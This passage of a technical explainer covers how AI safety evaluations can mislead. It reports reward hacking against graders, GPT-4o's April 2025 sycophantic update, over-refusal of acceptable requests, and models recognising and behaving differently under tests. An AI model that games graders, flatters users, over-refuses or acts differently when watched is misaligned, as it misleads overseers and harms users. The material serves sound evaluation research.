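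Developers can also test a reward model before using it in training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) usually requires the model to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Of its 1,865 prompts, 450 concern safety.

Benchmark scores predicted results well when the reward model only had to choose among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from the same language model, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses. The tasks included mathematics, coding and factual questions but no test of refusals, so this figure doesn't show how well the safety score predicts safe behaviour.

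Training results were harder to predict. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the lowest-scoring ones gave worse results, but all those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well, provided they suited the model being trained. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement because they came from a different model family than the model being trained.

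Other studies found weaker relationships. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results among the best reward models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between the reward models' ranking accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

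Part of the reason is that accuracy counts all ranking mistakes equally. In a simplified policy where each response $y$ has its own adjustable score, that score grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the best response has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, an adequate one has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 0.8, and all others have a reward of −1. The adequate response's score then grows 89 times as fast as the best one's, and training can stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the adequate response −1 removes this obstacle.

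Mistakes also do little harm if the overrated responses still score below the policy's average, because training usually makes those responses rarer. When Shang and colleagues left such mistakes out of the count, accuracy usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation remained below 0.4.

They also prove that, for a fixed amount of training, errors on very improbable responses have a negligible effect. The probability below which an error is negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier example of a rare overrated answer that took over the policy.

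Correlations can also be low because the reward models are too similar. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76%, and the correlation between that accuracy and training results was 0.37. A score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95. A reward model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as a response's length, and training will then reward responses for that feature. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that with a 7B reward model, scores tended to rise because the policy wrote longer answers, while with a 72B model, response lengths were much more stable.

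A benchmark closer to the intended use may help reveal the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with results than those of general benchmarks do. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, offers weaker evidence. Its specialised benchmark had a correlation of 0.70 with the quality of selected responses, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported significance levels imply that it tested only nine reward models, too few to tell those figures apart.

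Scores on tests of the language model itself can be unreliable predictors too. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared scores on a sycophancy benchmark with the outcomes of reinforcement learning in three environments. The correlation was robust in only one environment. In another, leaving out a single model could remove or reverse it.

On this evidence, a benchmark is useful for rejecting a poor reward model, but it can't show which of several good ones will produce the safest policy.

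### Comparing the curves at each checkpoint

Developers can save the model at regular intervals during training and measure both the stand-in and the criterion on each saved version. Each row below changes one thing from the row before, so the row where the curves separate suggests the source of the gap.

| Measurement at each checkpoint | Change from the row above | Likely source if the curves part here |
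|---|---|---|
| Average loss on held-out labelled examples | | |
| Share of wrong decisions on the same examples | Decisions replace the loss | Smoothing |
| Wrong decisions on each rare or serious kind of case | Cases are separate | Averaging |
| Training grader's verdicts on the model's new responses | The model writes the text | Given text |
| Outside grader's verdicts on the same responses | The grader is different | Wrong grader or label |
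| Outside grader's verdicts on unfamiliar prompts | The prompts are different | Changed data |

If the loss falls while the share of wrong decisions stays the same, training is changing the model's confidence but not its decisions. If the loss and the ranking errors on the supplied response pairs both fall while the model's own responses get worse, the supplied responses are probably the problem. Chen and colleagues saw this late in training Pythia 2.8B. Reinforcement learning has no supplied responses, so its comparison starts with the training grader.

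The sources can overlap. A grader may be accurate on the original model's responses and fail only on the new kinds of response that training produces. The graders then disagree partly because the responses have changed. Comparing the graders on the original model's responses helps separate the two sources. Both were present in the medical run with a weak grader, described earlier.

Yang and colleagues made this comparison every 20 steps, using the training grader and a stronger model from another company. The stronger model cost 20 times as much, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. In medicine, the difference between the two graders' scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

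The growth matters more than the size. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a grader's score as

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

A constant bias makes the grader's scores too high by a fixed amount, but they still rise and fall with quality. If the scores rise while quality falls, the bias is growing. Yang and colleagues point out one remaining possibility, that the stronger grader's own errors change as the model changes.

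The reward on training prompts did not reveal the gap. Over the last 200 steps of the medical run, the training grader awarded 98% on these prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, it awarded about 68%, while the stronger grader awarded 28%. The unfamiliar prompts came from a deliberately hard test set, so the drop from 98% to 68% partly reflects their difficulty.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside grader. At each checkpoint they put the rubric $C$ into the model's instructions, sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and calculated

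$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}.$$

$\Delta$ is usually negative and approaches zero as what the model writes without seeing the rubric becomes closer to what it would write with the rubric. Within each of four training runs, $\Delta$ correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from three leading models. $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of that score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run.

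This means $\Delta$ can signal when to stop training with little extra work, but only if the rubric is good. With the strong grader, $\Delta$ kept improving until medical training ended, even though the three judge models preferred the original model when they didn't use the rubric.

### Testing the finished model

The usual test is to have a **second grader**, a model that played no part in training, grade fresh responses. It should come from a different family than the training grader. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training grader's family also found that medical answers had become less appropriate, but it understated the decline. On nearly half of the physician-written criteria, it passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, up from about a quarter before training. Some judges should also grade without the rubric, so that they can detect problems it omits.

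**Human labels.** People can label a random sample of responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their three leading models this way, and agreement with medical and science experts was about as high as human graders reach with one another. The labels can also correct a grader's overall figures. Let $a$ be the share of harmful responses that it flags, $b$ the share of harmless ones that it flags, and $q$ the share of all responses that it flags. The true harmful share is then

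$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

If the grader flags 5% of responses, catches 70% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the true share of harmful responses is 4.4%. When harm is rare, this estimate is very sensitive to $b$, the share of harmless responses wrongly flagged. With 2.1% of responses flagged, the estimate is 0.15% if $b$ is 2% and zero if $b$ is 2.1%. The labels used to measure the grader's error rates must also come from the trained model's responses, because training can make those errors much more common.

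Human approval is a different measurement from a human verdict on the criterion. LMArena voters are human too, and their votes go against refusals.

**Paired prompts.** Developers can test harmful prompts together with similar harmless ones, as in XSTest, and report both error rates.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** Test prompts should differ from the training data in the ways real use will, such as length, language, topic or number of turns. Changing one of these at a time makes it easier to identify the cause of a failure.

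**Automated auditing.** One model, the auditor, can invent situations and play the user over several turns, while another model judges the transcripts. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in 2025. Unlike a fixed test set, the auditor can adapt to the answers and follow up on suspicious ones. But its assumptions about what might go wrong shape its search, and the judge, like other graders, can make mistakes, as SpecEval's judges did with CPR instructions.

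The table gives published cases from earlier sections.

| Test | What it found | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second grader | Medical answers got worse while rubric scores rose | Mistakes that both graders make |
| Human labels | At least 714 of 1,000 responses were safe, but a cost model passed 94 | Failures too rare for the sample |
| Paired prompts | A model with a perfect safety result refused every acceptable request | Types of request outside the set |
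| Unfamiliar inputs | A probe trained on short texts missed 88% of harmful long ones | Differences nobody thought to include |
| Automated check (SpecEval) | Two companies' models gave refusals that broke OpenAI's style rule | Situations the auditor doesn't invent |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can pass many tests and still fail a criterion that none of them measures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy.

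OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

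Before release, the evidence conflicted:

- **Offline tests** of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- **User trials** (A/B tests), in which a small number of users tried the new model, suggested that they liked it.
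- **Expert testers** didn't specifically report sycophancy. Some were worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trials were weak evidence against the testers' concern because their metrics, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The trial could show that training had raised approval, but not whether approval still indicated good advice.

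OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and user trials, check adherence to the Model Spec more thoroughly, and let some users opt in to early trials. It acknowledged that tests won't catch everything and that some problems appear only in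 real use.

### Test sets that leak into training

A test loses value once its prompts, or close copies of them, enter the training data. Suppose a model fails on 20% of unfamiliar prompts and on none that it has memorised. If 30% of the test has leaked, the model's apparent failure rate is 14% instead of 20%.

Tests can leak into training without any cheating, because developers may train on public data that contain the test or deliberately use it to fix a weakness. Lu and colleagues used XSTest's harmless prompts to reduce over-refusal, so they measured the result on OR-Bench instead. Choosing among many versions of a model by their scores on one test also favours versions that happen to suit that test, even if none of its prompts were in the training data.

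Developers may have tuned their reward models to the first version of RewardBench. For the second version, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased user conversations and checked for overlap with twenty common tests. Leading reward models scored around 20 points lower on it than on the original. That drop alone could reflect harder questions, but scores on the two versions also agreed less closely for other groups' reward models than for ones the researchers had trained themselves. The researchers take this difference as a possible sign of tuning.

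Leakage and repeated use can also make scores cluster near the top. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had largely lost their ability to separate the best models. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had this problem, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Private or regularly replaced prompts help, but a private test can still leak indirectly if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

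### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, even if it has never seen that test before. Suppose it answers harmfully 1% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and 10% of real ones, developers will measure a harmful answer rate of 1.8%, but the rate in real use will be 4.6%.

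Recent models are good at telling test conversations from real ones when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 test and real conversations and asked 12 models about them, for instance whether the exchange served a practical task or measured a model's performance. They scored each conversation by averaging a model's answers to up to five questions chosen for that model. A random test conversation scored higher than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

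These figures depend on which real conversations are used. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores. The method also relies on models answering honestly.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as an evaluation in fewer than 5% of their written reasoning traces, in every condition. But Li and colleagues note that in alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

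A model can also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes of internal states could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. This doesn't establish that the models recognized the tests, since a probe can also respond to differences in topic or format.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Researchers can test this by altering the internal signals associated with recognition. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), such changes have affected how often models comply with harmful requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing signs of recognition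 made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some test scenarios. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open reasoning models in which adding or removing statements in the reasoning about being in a test had at most small effects on answers. The results may differ because such statements matter less than the internal signals.

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it believes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, so the result could be too favourable or too harsh. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

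Tests can be built from real use. A method from OpenAI removes the last response from a real conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. These traces affected how real the conversations seemed, so the method may not completely hide that it is a test. It also can't show how users would have reacted to the new responses. Classifiers avoid both problems in shadow deployment, where they score live traffic without affecting it, but a chatbot's answers have to reach users before anyone can see how the conversation continues.

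## How many tests does it take to rule out rare failures?

To show that failures are rarer than one in 100,000, a developer needs to run about 300,000 tests without a failure. In general, the number of tests needed is about three divided by the maximum failure rate. This assumes that the tests are independent, the prompts are like those in real use and the grader makes no mistakes. Some methods estimate rarer failures from fewer tests, but they rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

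### The rule of three

A model that fails in a share $p$ of conversations passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since $-\log 0.05 = 2.996$. At any higher failure rate, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, so the developer can put the rate at $3/n$ or less with 95% confidence.

A thousand tests without a failure therefore put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows 30,000 failures in ten million conversations. The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ if one of the $n$ tests fails, and to about $6.3/n$ if two fail.

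Tests that resemble each other count for less. If a thousand prompts consist of ten rewordings each of 100 requests, and the model treats all rewordings alike, they count as only 100 tests and the limit is 3%. The rule also fails when a developer chooses a model by its test results. If a developer tries 20 versions that each fail 0.3% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a thousand tests by luck, so the chosen version needs a fresh set of tests.

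The rule also concerns the average over conversations, so it doesn't show that any particular prompt is safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave open models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always picking the most likely token, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling. Some of that increase could come from errors by the model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flag even if Llama never gave a harmful answer.

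### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose a model gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time, and a grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The grader flags 1.09% of all responses, about eleven times the true harm rate, and 92% of its flags are false alarms.

The correction given earlier recovers the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.0109-0.01}{0.9-0.01} \approx 0.001,$$

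where $q$ is the share of all responses flagged, $a$ of harmful ones and $b$ of harmless ones. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval, because $a$ and $b$ are themselves estimates from human-labelled examples.

For example, if the grader flags 10 of 1,000 responses that people labelled harmless, $b$ could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected harm rate could be from zero to 0.7%. Estimating $b$ to within 0.04 percentage points would take about 250,000 responses labelled harmless.

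The formula doesn't work if the grader flags nothing, because with $q = 0$ the corrected rate is zero or negative no matter how many defects the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the grader reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

Another approach starts from the human labels and uses the grader to adjust them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares the correction above with this method, called PPI++, which estimates the harm rate as

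$$\hat p = h + \lambda\,(q_{\text{large}} - q_{\text{small}}).$$

Here $h$ is the harmful share in a small human-labelled sample, $q_{\text{small}}$ is the share of that sample the grader flags, and $q_{\text{large}}$ is the share it flags in a much larger unlabelled sample. If the grader flags a larger share of the small sample than of the large one, the small sample probably contained more harm than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment and is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

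This helps much less when harm is rare. With the grader above and a harm rate of 10%, the best adjustment is as useful as having five times as many human labels. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it is only as useful as having 8% more labels, because nearly all the flags are false alarms.

Reusing a grader's measured error rates for a new model reduces the number of labels needed, but it assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the new model's responses as on the old model's. Training a model against the grader can change those rates, as the rubric experiments showed.

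### A safety test built into training

A statistical test can also be part of the training procedure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* does this with a method called HC-RLHF, which builds on Safe RLHF's limit on average cost:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set that training never uses.
2. Train the model to be helpful under a pessimistic limit, $\bar C + K s \le \tau$. Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the responses' costs, and $\tau$ is the real limit. With the paper's constants and a batch of 128 responses, $K$ is about 0.5.
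3. Let the trained model answer the $m$ safety prompts, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost, $U = \bar C + t\,s/\sqrt{m}$, where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution.
4. Return the model if $U \le \tau$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer can keep the previous model.

The pessimism in step 2 makes the model more likely to pass. It is needed because training reuses the same prompts, so the cost measured on them can be lower than on new prompts.

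With 4,000 safety prompts, a standard deviation of 3 and 90% confidence, the upper bound is 0.06 above the measured average cost. A model with a measured average of −0.05 would therefore fail a limit of zero, and one with −0.10 would pass.

In 30 runs with Qwen2 1.5B, every model passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, the same bound the method guarantees. The test never rejected a model, so these runs also don't show how well it catches unsafe ones.

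The researchers then tried five limits from 0 to −12 on Llama 3.2 3B, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. It judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

### What passing guarantees

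At 90% confidence, HC-RLHF returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit in at most 10% of runs. The share of returned models that exceed the limit can be higher. If training always produced models slightly above the limit, up to 10% of them would pass the safety test and be returned, so every returned model would exceed the limit. The guarantee assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the safety prompts.

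The guarantee covers the average of a learned cost, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Zero also has no fixed meaning on this scale, because HC-RLHF's cost model was trained only on pairwise comparisons, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF's cost model.

A cost of 1 or 0 would limit the share of harmful responses instead, but the bound in step 3 would be unreliable. If all 4,000 responses were safe, the standard deviation would be zero, and so would the formula's upper limit on the harm rate. The paper offers another bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality and would give a limit of 1.7%. The calculation behind the rule of three gives 0.06% at the same 90% confidence.

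### Forecasting from near misses

A probability shows how close a model came to failing, which a pass/fail result doesn't. A continuous score like this can be a problem in training because it can improve without changing any verdict, but the same property makes it useful in testing, where it reveals near misses before any failure occurs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used near misses to predict failures in larger deployments. For each test query they measured the probability $p$ that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, the highest scores often follow a straight line,

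$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extended the line to larger $n$. A straight line means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | Test data |
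| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Test data |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly find no failures here, but the scores would still give a warning.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all test and deployment sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

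Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query's failure probability would exceed one half.

The method did worse on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used chat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

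They identify two assumptions that can fail: that the highest scores follow a straight line, and that the test set includes the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. If one prompt in 100,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of ten million prompts will include about 100. If scores on common prompts are poor predictors of scores on the rare kind, a better formula can't fix the forecast.

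### Making rare failures easier to sample

Forecasts like these need each query's failure probability, which is expensive to measure by repeated sampling. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from a model that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations. They then estimated the original model's failure probability as

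$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i \mid x)}\; h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of a failure. In 500 samples, about 100 such answers would add up to 0.05 failures, or 0.01%.

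The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Some, such as a probability of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, are too small to check by ordinary sampling. The estimates can also change greatly with a request's wording. Rephrasing another request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

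Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest risk among unseen queries, with good results. This prediction task was fairly easy because they randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test and deployment sets. Most of the "unseen" queries were therefore rewordings of requests in the test set.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a newer method that needs no unsafe version of the model. They pause the original model partway through many responses and use its internal states to judge which ones might turn harmful. They continue those several times and drop some of the others. Each partial response has a weight, which is split among its copies. If a response with a weight of 0.001 becomes ten copies, each copy counts for 0.0001.

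The estimate is correct on average even if the internal states are a poor guide, though it then varies more from run to run. A developer can also reuse the same responses to estimate the failure rate under a different definition of harm. The rate can change a great deal with the definition, for instance if the developer counts every answer to a forbidden request instead of only harmful ones. By comparison, plain sampling needs about a million responses to reliably estimate the rate of a one-in-100,000 failure.

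### Low-probability estimation

The sampling methods above start from a fixed prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. They measured these probabilities using over four billion prompts and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested methods that had to estimate each probability with only about 65,000 runs of the model.

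Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for prompts that produce the token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find such a prompt. It splits the model's final internal state for each prompt into two parts, then combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another. This turns 65,000 states into more than four billion combinations, but assumes the two parts are independent.

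The table converts their average errors into factors. An error of 5 means an estimate was typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen independently | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen jointly | 6.1 | 5.3 |

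These figures make all the methods look better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which a developer wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to give estimates that were too high.

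Their own method divides a rare event into more common steps. An event with a probability of one in a million could be split into six steps, each with a 10% chance. The method moves a set of internal states towards the target token one step at a time and multiplies together the shares that get through each step. It was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a release decision, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

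Both studies used models with at most four layers and predicted single tokens, so their error figures don't apply to harmful answers from a commercial chatbot.

### Training on the estimate

Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability, if the estimate is differentiable. The estimate would then become another stand-in, and its accuracy before training would no longer be enough reason to trust it.

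Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and trained it so that forecasts of its worst leaks would be more accurate. In one version without safeguards, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method blocks the part of each update that would directly raise a risk score. It cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

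The risk score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and in 170 of those the leak came after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. If its replies count as independent tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.04% on its leak rate for such prompts.
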